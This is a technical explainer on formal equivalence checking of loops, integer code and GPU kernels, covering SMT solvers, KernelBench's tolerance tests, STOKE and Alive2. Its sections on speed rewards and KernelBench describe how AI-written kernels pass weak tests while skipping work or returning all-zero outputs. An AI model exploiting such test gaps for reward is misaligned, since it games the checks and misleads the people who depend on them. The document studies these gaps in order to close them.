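# Limits of formal equivalence checking for loops, memory and parallel GPU code

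## Equivalence checking, GPU kernels and speed rewards

Formal equivalence checking uses mathematical proof to establish that two programs, or two circuit designs, give the same results on every input. Chip designers use it to confirm that the logic gates they send to the factory still compute what the original description did, after a long series of tools and some manual edits have changed the design. In software, it is usually needed when someone has rewritten a working program to make it faster and must know that the results stayed the same. The trusted program is the reference, and the rewritten one is the candidate.

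Programs for graphics processors (GPUs) go through many such rewrites. A kernel is a function that thousands of GPU threads run at once, each on its own part of the data. A few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, account for nearly all the computation in a large language model. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes how engineers write kernels for these same operations again for each GPU generation, number format and programming language. Language models now write kernels too. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 single-operation problems. In an independent re-check, 22 of its kernels ran faster than the best version available in PyTorch, the standard library for AI programs.

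### Equivalence, refinement and the three verdicts

A candidate program A and a reference program B are equivalent if A(x) = B(x) for every allowed input x. The user states in advance what is allowed, for example that the input is a tensor (an array of numbers) with 4 rows and 64 columns and that the output buffer does not overlap the input buffer. Two programs can agree under some conditions and disagree under looser ones, so a claim of equivalence means little without its conditions.

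Equivalence is too strict a requirement for many optimisations. C and C++ leave the result of some operations undefined. If a program adds 1 to the largest signed integer, for example, the language standard permits any behaviour. A compiler may therefore replace the test `x + 1 > x` with `true`, although many processors would compute `false` for that one integer. This replacement is a refinement, which means that wherever the reference's behaviour is defined, the candidate does something the reference could have done. Elsewhere, the candidate may do anything. The reverse replacement is not a refinement, because it would introduce undefined behaviour into a program that had none. In kernels, the typical undefined case is an access past the end of a buffer.

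Many equivalence checkers leave the decision to an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. The formula may speak of integers, bit-vectors (the fixed-width integers of a processor), arrays or real numbers. The checker gives the solver the opposite of what the user hopes for. Is there an input on which the outputs differ? In symbols, the solver searches for an x such that

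allowed(x) and A(x) ≠ B(x).

If no such x exists, the solver returns "unsat" and the checker reports "equivalent". If the solver finds such an x, it returns "sat" along with the x, and the checker reports "inequivalent". If the solver runs out of time, or the formula is of a kind it cannot decide, the checker reports "unknown".

Vu and Tan found a bug in the hardshrink function of attorch, a public kernel library. PyTorch's hardshrink returns x when |x| > λ and zero otherwise. The attorch version differs only when |x| equals λ, where it returns x instead of zero. A solver can find this case directly. With the default λ = 0.5, the input 0.5 gives 0 in PyTorch and 0.5 in attorch.

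Anyone can confirm an inequivalent verdict by running both programs on the input x and comparing the outputs. An equivalent verdict cannot be confirmed this quickly, so its reliability depends on the checker. A checker is sound if every pair it declares equivalent is equivalent under the stated model, which may include simplifications such as treating floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. It is complete for a class of programs if it recognises every equivalent pair in that class. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "equivalent" would be complete. No checker has both properties for all programs, because equivalence is undecidable.

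*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) uses the same two terms for bug finding, where a sound tool misses no bugs and a complete tool reports only real ones. Its checker, Dirigo, reports a difference between outputs only after reproducing it on the actual programs. This makes Dirigo complete in that sense, but it also makes it miss some bugs.

### How a GPU runs a kernel

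The following kernel adds up numbers in blocks of 256. The language is CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of C++ for its GPUs.

```
__global__ void block_sum(const float* in, float* out) {
    __shared__ float s[256];
    int t = threadIdx.x;
    s[t] = in[blockIdx.x * 256 + t];
    __syncthreads();
    for (int k = 128; k >= 32; k /= 2) {
        if (t < k) s[t] += s[t + k];
        __syncthreads();
    }
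    if (t < 32) {
        float v = s[t];
        for (int d = 16; d > 0; d /= 2)
            v += __shfl_down_sync(0xffffffff, v, d);
        if (t == 0) out[blockIdx.x] = v;
    }
}
```

Suppose the input holds 65,536 numbers. The CPU program launches the kernel as a grid of 256 thread blocks with 256 threads each. These sizes and the kernel's arguments form the launch configuration. All 65,536 threads run the same code and differ only in their block index and thread index.

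Each thread first copies one number from global memory to shared memory. Global memory is visible to every thread in the launch and keeps its contents between launches. Shared memory is small and fast, belongs to a single block, and lasts only as long as that block. The variables `t` and `v` are private to each thread.

The next call, `__syncthreads()`, is a barrier that no thread in the block passes until all of them have reached it. After the barrier, thread 0 reads `s[128]`, which thread 128 writes beforehand. Without the barrier, the read might come before the write, and the sum would depend on timing. This would be a data race, which is a pair of unordered accesses to the same location, at least one of them a write.

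In the first round of the loop, 128 threads each add one number from the upper half of the array to one in the lower half, leaving 128 partial sums. Two more rounds reduce these to 64 and then 32. A single warp then finishes the sum. A warp is a set of 32 threads that advance together and can pass values directly to one another. The instruction `__shfl_down_sync` gives each thread the value of `v` from the thread `d` places further along. After five such exchanges, thread 0 has the total for its block and writes it to global memory.

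The array `out` now contains 256 block totals. Blocks cannot wait for each other within an ordinary launch, so the CPU program launches the kernel again with a single block to add the totals.

NVIDIA's compiler translates this code into PTX, a virtual instruction set that stays stable across GPU generations. Triton, a Python-based language for kernels, also compiles to PTX, so a checker that works on PTX can compare kernels written in different languages. According to Vu and Tan, PTX is the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents publicly, and every load, store and barrier appears in it as an explicit instruction. The checker executes these instructions on variables instead of numbers, a technique called symbolic execution, so that `out[0]` becomes the formula in₀ + in₁ + … + in₂₅₅. It runs the reference in the same way and compares the two formulas.

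Changing `k >= 32` to `k > 32` breaks the kernel. The loop now stops with 64 partial sums in shared memory, but the warp adds only the first 32, so half the block's numbers are left out of the total. The broken kernel also does one less round of work than the correct one.

### Speed rewards

Reinforcement learning is a way of training in which a procedure scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A speed reward is a score for making code faster. In its simplest form it looks like this:

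reward = (reference's running time) ÷ (candidate's running time) if the candidate passes a correctness check, and 0 if it fails.

A candidate that takes 1 millisecond where the reference takes 2 earns a reward of 2. To earn it, the candidate only has to pass the check, which an incorrect program can sometimes do. Skipping part of the work is an easy way to save time, so a speed reward favors wrong programs that pass, and training makes them more common. Agarwal and colleagues found a kernel that passed with a score of 283× after writing 0.3% of its output, even though they had not trained the model for speed.

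The check is usually a differential test, which runs the candidate and the reference on the same sampled inputs and compares their outputs within a tolerance. Some tolerance is needed because floating-point addition rounds at each step. The block sum above adds its numbers in a different order from a plain loop, so the two totals can differ in their last digits even though both programs are correct.

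### How KernelBench tests a kernel

The best-known test of this kind is part of *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how well language models write kernels. It has 250 tasks at three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole neural networks. A fourth level, added later, covers models from the Hugging Face library. Each task consists of a reference written in PyTorch and a function that generates its inputs. One task is to multiply a 256 by 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 by 256 matrix. The shapes of the matrices are fixed, and only their entries vary.

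Ouyang and colleagues designed KernelBench for evaluation, but it is now also used for training. The project's description, as copied on Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench* page, lists a companion package that runs a model's kernels and converts the results into rewards.

To pass, a candidate must match the reference on five random inputs. The benchmark then times both programs over 100 runs and divides the mean times to get the speedup. Agarwal and colleagues quote the comparison code as of September 2026. For each output element, with r from the reference and c from the candidate, it requires

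|r − c| ≤ τ + τ·|c|,

where τ is 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit ones.

Ouyang and colleagues chose to test each kernel on five inputs after an experiment with 100 generated kernels and 100 random inputs. Fifty kernels passed on every input, 19 computed wrong values on every input, and the others crashed, did not compile or returned outputs of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. This is a fair reason not to test on more samples from the same distribution, but it is weak evidence about inputs that the distribution almost never produces, because 100 samples would miss those too.

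The benchmark's developers at Stanford describe its latest numbered version in Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. They enlarged the tensors because many tasks had finished within microseconds, so the overhead of launching a kernel dominated the measured time. They also added an optional mix of input distributions, but the standard normal is still the default. The UK government's version of v0.1, Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, still uses five inputs by default and requires a pass on every one.

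Version 0.1 also repaired tasks whose output hardly depended on the input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had given two examples of the problem, and equivalence checking would help with only the second. The first is the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that sum to one, so its mean is the same for every input. A kernel that returns that constant is equivalent to the reference, so an equivalence checker would not reject it, and the fault is in the task. The second is relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If the sampled inputs never exceed 2, a kernel that always returns zero passes the test. An equivalence checker would reject this kernel because it gives the wrong output for inputs such as x = 3.

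Tolerance checks can still accept wrong outputs when the correct values are small. In KernelBench's softmax task, each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical output value is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. This is far below either tolerance, so an all-zero output passes. Agarwal and colleagues found that all-zero outputs pass 4 of the first 60 single-operation tasks with 16-bit numbers and 2 with 32-bit numbers. They propose measuring error relative to the size of the output and checking properties such as whether each softmax row sums to one, which would catch these cases.

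Rescaling the tolerance does not help with a kernel that is wrong only on unusual inputs. Biberstein and colleagues found the loop error described above, a block-wide sum that stops one round early, in an AI-written kernel that had passed KernelBench's test. After the sum, the program applies GELU, which is almost flat and close to zero for strongly negative inputs. KernelBench's random inputs make the sum strongly negative, with or without the missing half. Across 400,000 sampled output values, the correct and broken programs differed by at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, well within the tolerance of 10⁻² that the paper reports. KernelBench's current tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers might have exposed this kernel. A solver can construct an input that makes the error large.

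### Four blind spots

Vu and Tan studied 82 bugs in published kernel libraries and name four reasons why differential tests miss bugs.

1. Unsampled inputs. The hardshrink bug appears only when an input equals the threshold exactly, which random sampling almost never produces.
2. Implicit inputs. A result can depend on something other than the kernel's arguments. One summation kernel adds its result to a memory cell that nobody has set to zero. If the cell happens to contain zero during the test, the sum is right; if it contains c, the sum is off by c.
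3. Unchecked outputs. A test compares the output tensor, but a kernel can write elsewhere. One kernel always writes 4,096 values per block, even when the output has room for 64. Those 64 are correct, and the other 4,032 overwrite whatever lies behind them in memory.
4. Errors below tolerance. A normalisation kernel has to recover a variance from a stored value that includes a small constant ε. It adds ε where it should subtract it, and the variance comes out too large by 2ε. With a small ε the formula is wrong on every input and the test still passes.

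More random inputs would help only with the first of these categories, and slowly. Other tests can catch some bugs in the second and third. A tester can fill memory with garbage before each run, and NVIDIA's memory-checking tool, compute-sanitizer, caught three of the six bugs that Vu and Tan classify as unchecked outputs. The fourth is harder, since a tolerance tight enough to expose a small logical error may also reject a correct kernel that adds numbers in a different order. These four categories account for 30 of the 82 bugs. An ordinary comparison with an independent reference at the right settings would have exposed most of the others.

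*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that KernelBench and similar benchmarks test each kernel at a single tensor shape, and that kernels that mishandle the edges of their data can pass there and fail at other shapes. A proof that fixes the shapes and launch settings as constants likewise applies only to that configuration. It covers every input value within the configuration, and it needs no tolerance if the checker treats the numbers as exact reals, but it then ignores rounding.

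Ouyang and colleagues left formal verification to future work, and checkers for GPU kernels now exist. They still return "unknown" on some kernels and cannot process others. A training process that rewarded only proved speedups would give no reward for those kernels, however good the candidate was.

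## Why loop-free code can be checked by a solver

In loop-free code each instruction runs at most once, so a single finite formula can describe everything the code does. An equivalence checker can therefore put two such programs into one solver query.

### From code to a formula

This C function halves a 32-bit integer without a division instruction, which is slow on most processors:

```
int half(int x) {
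    if (x < 0) x = x + 1;
    return x >> 1;
}
```

The operator `>>` is an arithmetic right shift here. It moves every bit one place to the right and fills the leftmost bit with a copy of the sign bit. The reference is the expression `x / 2`.

The checker first gives the value from each assignment a fresh name, because `x` changes during the run and a variable in a formula must keep one value. The input becomes x₀ and the incremented value becomes x₁. Fresh names also keep the formula short. If a program ran the line `x = x + x` twenty times, substituting each result into the next line would produce an expression with more than a million copies of the input, while fresh names give twenty short equations.

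The branch becomes an if-then-else term, which contains both possible values of `x` and the condition that selects one of them. Thirty such branches in a row create about a billion paths through a program but add only thirty such terms to its formula.

Each operator then becomes a bit-vector operation of the right width. Addition wraps around at 2³², as it does on the processor, and signed and unsigned comparisons are separate operations. Finally, the checker asserts that the two outputs differ:

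```
x1 = x0 + 1
x2 = if x0 < 0 then x1 else x0
a  = x2 >> 1
b  = x0 / 2
a ≠ b
```

No 32-bit value of x₀ satisfies all five lines, so the solver returns "unsat", which proves that `half` agrees with `x / 2` on every input.

Suppose someone removes the `if` to save an instruction, leaving the candidate as `x >> 1`. The query becomes x₀ >> 1 ≠ x₀ / 2, and the solver finds a solution such as x₀ = −1. All 32 bits of −1 are ones, and the shift fills the empty position with a copy of the sign bit, so the candidate returns −1. The reference returns 0, because C requires division to round −0.5 towards zero. The shift always rounds down, so the two programs disagree on every negative odd number, a quarter of all inputs. If the user declares that x is never negative, the checker adds x₀ ≥ 0 to the query and the solver returns "unsat".

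Checking refinement takes a slightly longer last line, because inputs on which the reference is undefined must not count as failures. With A as the candidate and B as the reference, the solver looks for an allowed x such that

B is defined on x, and (A is undefined on x or A(x) ≠ B(x)).

### How the solver answers

Bit-blasting is the dominant approach to deciding bit-vector formulas (Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar, 2024, *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions*). The solver turns every bit into a true-or-false variable and every operation into a circuit of logic gates. A SAT solver, which handles only such variables, then looks for values that satisfy the whole circuit.

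Doubling a number shows how this works. The candidate is `x << 1`, which shifts every bit one place to the left and puts a zero on the right. The reference is `x + x`. The bits of x are b₀, b₁, …, b₃₁, starting from the right. The addition circuit goes through the columns in the same order, adding two input bits and a carry cᵢ in each. The sum bit sᵢ is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the next carry cᵢ₊₁ is 1 if at least two of them are.

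When the program adds x to itself, both input bits in column i are bᵢ. Together they contribute either 0 or 2, so

sᵢ = cᵢ and cᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ.

The first carry is 0, so s₀ = 0 and sᵢ = bᵢ₋₁ in every other column. The left shift produces the same bits, and both programs lose the top bit b₃₁. The outputs could differ only in a column where bᵢ₋₁ ≠ bᵢ₋₁, which is impossible, so the solver returns "unsat".

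On larger circuits, the SAT solver has to search by assuming values for some bits and working out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a clause that excludes that combination of values. A clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. The solver derives new clauses by resolution, which concludes "P or R" from "P or q" and "R or not q". If it derives a clause with no conditions, nothing can satisfy the formula. Liew, Beame and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Properties of Bit-vector Multiplication Using Cutting Planes Reasoning*, note that one can extract a resolution proof from the record of such a run. A separate, much simpler program can then check that proof step by step.

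The question is decidable because the formula is finite and machine words have a fixed width, so a checker could in principle try every input. But a function of two 64-bit arguments has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. The solver covers them all in one query, since a single clause can exclude an enormous number of inputs.

### Where multiplication and division defeat solvers

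A solver can still take too long to answer a decidable question. Deciding bit-vector formulas is NEXPTIME-complete in general, which means it needs exponential time in the worst case. Real code is usually far from the worst case, but wide multiplication and division often come close to it.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give a small example with timings. The rewrite replaces the unsigned comparison

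(x / y) · y ≤ x

with `true`. This is correct because unsigned division rounds down, so multiplying the quotient by y cannot give more than x. They passed the 32-bit version to Alive2, a solver-based checker for the LLVM compiler framework, and it had no answer after two hours. With 8-bit words, a program could simply try all 65,536 pairs.

This rewrite came from a set of 30 correct, loop-free rewrites of fixed-width integer code. Alive2 proved 15 of them in under a second each. Liao and colleagues had chosen the other 15 because they were difficult for a solver to finish within Alive2's usual 10-second limit. Given two hours for each, Alive2 proved only 5 of these, taking about 14 minutes on average for each proof. Because of this selection, the failure rate is a poor guide to how Alive2 handles ordinary compiler changes. The timings suggest that a longer limit helps only a little, which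 agrees with an earlier study of Alive2 in which raising the limit from one minute to five gave less than 5% more results.

Alive2 did much better on 30 incorrect rewrites, refuting 29 with a median time of about 0.1 seconds. The solver can refute a rewrite by finding one input on which it fails, but to prove a rewrite correct it has to show that no such input exists.

The circuits for multiplication are large. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes 32 one-bit adders. Multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 partial products, one for each pair of bits, and a grid of adders to sum them. SAT solvers often cope with millions of variables, so size alone does not explain the failures. Bit-blasting also hides the algebra. Anyone who knows that xy = yx can use it in one step, but a SAT solver is given two circuits and has to establish bit by bit that they are equal. Liew and colleagues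 cite an observation from 2016 that this was already intractable for 16-bit circuits.

Better search may not be enough to fix this. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, proved that any resolution proof of (xy)z = x(yz) for n-bit numbers needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as

2^(c · (n / log n)^(1/4)) for some constant c > 0.

The usual SAT solvers build resolution proofs, so no search strategy can avoid this growth. The theorem covers the standard multiplier circuits that solvers use, but its constants are too weak to give a useful bound at 64 bits. Liew credits the core of the proof to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol and provides a version in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step.

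The equation xy = yx has resolution proofs of polynomial length, but the shortest known proofs grow as n⁶ log n. For n = 32, n⁶ alone is about a billion.

### Ways around the multiplier

Solver developers therefore try to avoid passing multiplication to the SAT solver. Before bit-blasting, the major bit-vector solvers put products into a standard order, so that xy and yx become the same expression. They can also replace multiplication by a power of two with a shift. For example, `blockIdx.x * 256` in the block sum from the previous section becomes a left shift by 8. If the block size were a variable, the same index would need a full multiplier. This is one reason kernels are easier to check in a fixed configuration.

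Niemetz and colleagues built a more general method into the solver Bitwuzla. It replaces each product x · s with a new variable t and at first leaves out the constraint that t = x · s. If the simplified formula has no solution, neither does the original. If it has one, Bitwuzla checks whether t equals x · s. If the solution is x = 3, s = 6 and t = 1, for example, Bitwuzla can add the rule that t is odd exactly when x and s are both odd, which excludes this solution, and then solve the formula again. When none of its stored rules excludes a wrong solution, it adds the correct product for those specific values, such as t = 18 for x = 3 and s = 6. It builds the full multiplication circuit only as a last resort.

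Other solvers reason about whole numbers as well as bits. Liew and colleagues used solvers that work with linear inequalities over zeros and ones, which can directly express that the weighted sum of a circuit's output bits equals the product. These solvers proved that different multiplier designs give the same results at widths of up to 256 bits. The short proofs behind this result do not extend to associativity.

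### STOKE

A superoptimizer searches for the fastest program that computes the same function as a given one. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) presents STOKE, a superoptimizer for the 64-bit x86 processors in ordinary computers. STOKE makes random changes to a sequence of instructions, such as replacing an operand or swapping two instructions, and gives each version a score that combines errors and estimated running time, where lower is better. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and sometimes accepts one that raises it so that the search can move past versions that no single change improves.

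The solver was too slow to check every version because it could complete fewer than 100 checks per second, while STOKE could run nearly 500,000 tests per second. STOKE therefore tests each version first, by default on 32 inputs, and calls the solver only if all the outputs match. When the solver finds a failing input, STOKE adds it to the tests, so later versions with the same error fail quickly.

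To prove two programs equivalent, STOKE assumes they start in the same machine state and translates each instruction into a constraint on how the registers and memory change. The solver then searches for a starting state that makes the programs leave different values in a place that later code reads. Scratch registers may differ because later code doesn't read them. The translation has to include every side effect. For example, one of STOKE's programs contains `mov edx, edx`, which copies the lower half of a 64-bit register onto itself. On these processors, the instruction also sets the upper half to zero, and the program depends on that.

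That instruction appears in the best-known result, a Montgomery multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL. The routine multiplies two 64-bit numbers, one of which arrives in two halves, and adds two more 64-bit numbers to the 128-bit product. STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimized compiler output and found a version with 11 instructions. This version was 1.6 times as fast as the compiler gcc's output at a high optimization setting, and slightly faster than the assembly that experts had written for OpenSSL. The gcc version combined the results of four multiplications, while STOKE's used one instruction that returns the full product.

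Schkufza and colleagues report that STOKE automatically verified this program. Their solver failed to finish when a proof involved two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions, and some of their programs contained four. They therefore treated these operations as uninterpreted functions, so the solver could assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This is sound because two programs that agree for every possible function also agree when the function is multiplication. But that assumption alone cannot prove that one wide multiplication equals a combination of four narrow ones, and Schkufza and colleagues do not explain which further facts the solver used.

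Some incorrect programs come very close to passing the tests. A power of two has a single 1 among its bits, so if the task is to round a number up to the next power of two, a program that always returns zero is wrong in only one bit per test. STOKE's cost function scores that program as almost correct. Starting from random code, STOKE failed to find a correct program for this task or for two similar tasks, though it could still improve the original programs by making small changes.

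STOKE cannot handle loops as a whole. In a routine that walks through a linked list and doubles each entry, it optimized only the loop body, and its code ended up slower than gcc's. The body reads the current position from memory and writes it back on every pass. Keeping the position in a register would avoid this, but that also requires a change outside the loop body.

### Solver-checked optimizers in 2026

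Most current work is on peephole optimizations, which replace a few instructions with more efficient ones. LLVM developers routinely use Alive2 to check these rewrites before accepting them. Language models now do some of the search that STOKE did at random. Liao and colleagues describe two such systems from 2026. LPO finds optimizations that LLVM misses and formally verifies them, and LPG turns individual optimizations into general rules.

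A general rule should hold for words of any width, but an ordinary bit-vector solver's proof for 32-bit words does not cover 64-bit words, so Alive2 has to check each width separately. Trivet, a system built by Liao and colleagues, avoids this by proving rewrites in Lean. It splits the task into cases and proves the routine ones. A language model, GPT-5.5, writes the remaining proofs. Lean checks the result, so a mistake by the model cannot get a false rewrite accepted unless Lean itself is faulty.

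Trivet proved all 60 correct loop-free rewrites in the study, 30 of them for every permitted width. These included the 10 that Alive2 could not finish. Proving (x / y) · y ≤ x took 339 seconds. On easy rewrites, Trivet took a median of almost eight minutes, while Alive2 needed less than a second. A proof cost about $1.50 on average. Trivet's model of LLVM covers only integer instructions, not memory access or floating-point arithmetic, and it accepts only loops of one simple form.

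## Loops, bounded unrolling and invariants that relate two programs

The two C functions below add up the first n multiples of four, starting from zero. The reference multiplies in every iteration. The candidate keeps the current multiple in `t` and adds 4 to it each time.

```
unsigned reference(unsigned n) {
    unsigned s = 0;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
        s += 4 * i;
    return s;
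}

unsigned candidate(unsigned n) {
    unsigned s = 0, t = 0;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        s += t;
        t += 4;
    }
    return s;
}
```

For a single value of n, an equivalence checker can use the method from the previous section. If n is 3, it writes out each loop body three times and compares the two short formulas that result. One formula that covers every n would need as many copies of the body as the maximum number of iterations, which is over four billion here. For a program that reads a list of any length, there is no maximum.

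### Why no checker can decide every pair

Take any program P that needs no input, and build two functions from it:

- A(x) runs P for x steps and returns 1 if P has stopped by then, or 0 if it is still running.
- B(x) returns 0.

Both functions finish on every input, and they are equivalent exactly when P never stops. A checker that correctly answered "equivalent" or "inequivalent" for every pair could therefore determine whether any given program stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

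A checker that tries x = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a difference between A and B if there is one, but will run forever if they agree. Real computers have finite memory, so the argument does not strictly apply to them, but even a hundred bytes have 2⁸⁰⁰ possible states, too many to check one by one.

The argument rules out only a checker that accepts every program and always reaches a decision. A checker that sometimes answers "unknown" can still prove many useful pairs of programs equivalent. A checker can also limit itself to a class of programs for which the question is decidable. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) does this for kernels with fixed tensor sizes, where every loop runs a known number of times.

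### Checking only the first k iterations

Alive2, the LLVM checker from the previous section, unrolls loops up to a limit (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, *Alive2*, 2021). The user chooses a number k, and Alive2 replaces each loop with k copies of its body. A run that needs more iterations would jump back to the start of the loop after the last copy. Alive2 redirects this jump to a dead end, which makes the code loop-free, and excludes from the check every input on which either program reaches that dead end.

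A successful check therefore covers only the inputs on which both programs finish within k iterations. If the loop never runs more than k times, as in the three-round loop of the block sum, this is a full proof. Otherwise, the programs may still differ on inputs that need more iterations. Lopes and colleagues accepted this limit because they wanted to find compiler bugs without raising false alarms. They ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by the time of publication.

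The right k depends on the optimization. Vectorization, for example, rewrites a loop so that one instruction processes several array elements. If one iteration of the candidate does the work of 32 reference iterations, the checker has to unroll the reference 64 times to cover two iterations of the candidate.

*Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation* (Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a bug that Alive2 misses when the unrolling bound is small. The reference computes `a[i] += b[i] * c[i]` for every element of an array, and an outer loop repeats the whole computation. The candidate adds the condition `if (i < 2)`, so it updates only the first two elements. With a bound below 3, Alive2 never checks i = 2 and reports no difference. The candidate does far less work on a long array, so a speed reward that relied on this check would favor the buggy candidate.

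Even bounds below five can produce formulas that solvers cannot handle, and nested loops multiply the number of copies. In this example, a bound of 3 on both loops creates nine copies of the inner body. Jelvani and colleagues changed Alive2 to accept a separate bound for each loop. One outer iteration and three inner ones are enough to expose the bug, which creates only three copies. Their tool tries different combinations of bounds. When a check succeeds, it skips all smaller combinations, and when one times out, it skips all larger ones. This extended the checks on the Test Suite for Vectorizing Compilers (TSVC), a collection of small loop functions. It did not improve the checks on the compression programs bzip2 and gzip, mainly because they timed out whatever the bounds were.

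Some errors escape at every bound. Suppose the candidate for the sum above uses an 8-bit loop counter:

```
for (unsigned char i = 0; i < n; i++)
    s += 4 * i;
```

This agrees with the reference for every n up to 255. At n = 256 the loop never ends, because the counter wraps from 255 to 0 and is always less than 256. With k = 64, Alive2 ignores this input because the reference needs 256 iterations, which exceeds the bound. With k = 300 the reference finishes, but the candidate still exceeds the bound, so Alive2 ignores the input. A single test run with n = 256 and a time limit would catch the error.

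### An induction over both loops

A proof by induction can cover every n without unrolling. The checker runs the two loops side by side, one iteration of each at a time, and looks for a statement that holds whenever both programs reach the loop test. A statement of this kind is an invariant, and it is relational if it links variables of the two programs. With a prime marking the candidate's copies of `i` and `s`, this invariant works for the original pair:

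i = i′, s = s′ and t = 4·i.

At the start, i, i′, s, s′ and t are all zero, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at some loop test and i < n, so both programs enter the loop body. The reference adds 4·i to s, and the candidate adds t to s′. The sums remain equal because s = s′ and t = 4·i. The candidate then adds 4 to t, making it 4·(i + 1). Both counters go up by one, so the invariant holds again at the next test.

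Since i = i′, the two loops also stop at the same time. At that point s = s′, and the functions return the same value.

Each part of this argument is a loop-free problem for an SMT solver. For the middle part, the solver looks for values that satisfy both lines:

```
i = i'  and  s = s'  and  t = 4*i  and  i < n
s + 4*i ≠ s' + t   or   t + 4 ≠ 4*(i + 1)
```

It returns "unsat". The equations also hold when the numbers wrap around at 2³², because both sides wrap in the same way.

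The invariant needs the equation t = 4·i. If it includes only i = i′ and s = s′, the solver finds a failure at i = 0 and t = 1, where the reference adds 0 and the candidate adds 1. The candidate never reaches that state, so the programs are still equivalent. A failed induction may mean only that the invariant is too weak, in which case the checker has to find a stronger one or report "unknown".

Real bugs also break the induction. With the 8-bit counter, i = i′ fails after the iteration at 255, when one counter becomes 256 and the other wraps to 0. Another faulty candidate removes `i` and continues while `t < 4 * n`. For n = 2³⁰, the product 4·n wraps to 0, so the loop never starts and the function returns 0 instead of 2³¹. The solver finds this case when it checks that both loops stop together, but bounded unrolling would need more than a billion copies of the reference's loop body to find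 it.

### Product programs and alignment

A program that runs both originals is called a product program. The simplest one runs the reference to the end and then the candidate. Churchill, Padon and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, point out that this doesn't help with the proof, because the checker then has to summarize each loop completely. In the example, it would have to find that both sums equal 2·n·(n − 1), which also brings back the multiplication of two variables that solvers struggle with. For a loop that adds up array elements, no such short formula exists. Running the loops side by side avoids this, because the checker can prove the two sums equal without finding a formula for either.

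The two programs share no variables, so a product program can interleave their steps in any order without changing either result. The checker can choose whichever order makes the proof easiest. Farzan and Vandikas, in *Automated Hypersafety Verification*, search for a suitable set of orders and its proof at the same time.

Pairing each iteration of one loop with one iteration of the other is often the wrong choice. In an example from Churchill and colleagues, the reference flips all the bits of each 32-bit element of an array. The candidate flips two elements at a time with a 64-bit instruction, after handling the first element separately if the length is odd. For an array of length 5, the reference runs five iterations, while the candidate handles one element and then runs two iterations. The checker should pair the states in which both programs have finished 1, 3 or 5 elements.

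In all of these states, the two programs are about to process the same memory address. Each element takes four bytes, so if the reference uses a fixed base address a and a counter i, while the candidate moves a pointer p, the condition is

a + 4·i = p.

Churchill and colleagues call this an alignment predicate. The full invariant adds that the two memories are equal, that i ≤ len, and that the candidate has len − i elements left. The solver then shows that two iterations of the reference and one of the candidate preserve this invariant.

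It also has to rule out every other combination of steps. For example, the reference must not stop while the candidate still has elements left. The reference stops only when i ≥ len, which together with i ≤ len gives i = len, so the candidate has no elements left. The product program also must not contain a cycle in which only one program takes steps. Under these conditions, if either program finishes without an error, the other does too.

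### Finding the alignment and the invariant

*Data-Driven Equivalence Checking* (2013), by the developers of STOKE, the superoptimizer from the previous section, describes a way to prove whole loops equivalent. The method pairs the loops one to one, runs both programs on test inputs and uses linear algebra to guess the invariant from the recorded values.

For the sum of multiples of four with n = 3, the values at successive loop tests are:

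| i | t | s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |

The method looks for numbers a, b and c such that a·i + b·t + c = 0 in every row. The first row gives c = 0 and the second gives a = −4b, so the only equation that fits, apart from multiples of it, is t = 4·i. The method finds s = s′ the same way from the candidate's values.

Some guessed equations hold only in the tests. If every test used n = 3, the equation n = 3 would also fit the data, but the solver rejects it because n can have any value at the start. The checker drops the equations that the solver cannot prove and tries again with the rest, a procedure known as Houdini. Poor tests may leave the checker without a proof, but they cannot cause a false verdict of "equivalent", because the solver has to prove every equation that remains.

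Pairing iterations one to one fails when an optimizer unrolls a loop, as it nearly always does when vectorizing. Churchill and colleagues therefore use the test runs to find the alignment too. Their checker tries predicates of the form c₁·v₁ − c₂·v₂ = k, where v₁ and v₂ are values from the two programs and the coefficients are powers of two up to 16. This form can relate most pointers and counters. For each predicate, the checker pairs the states in the test runs that satisfy it, builds a product program from those pairs and tries that program on further test runs. It guesses the invariants and calls the solver only after this step. A typical benchmark had about 1,130 possible predicates, and on average 3% of them gave a usable product program.

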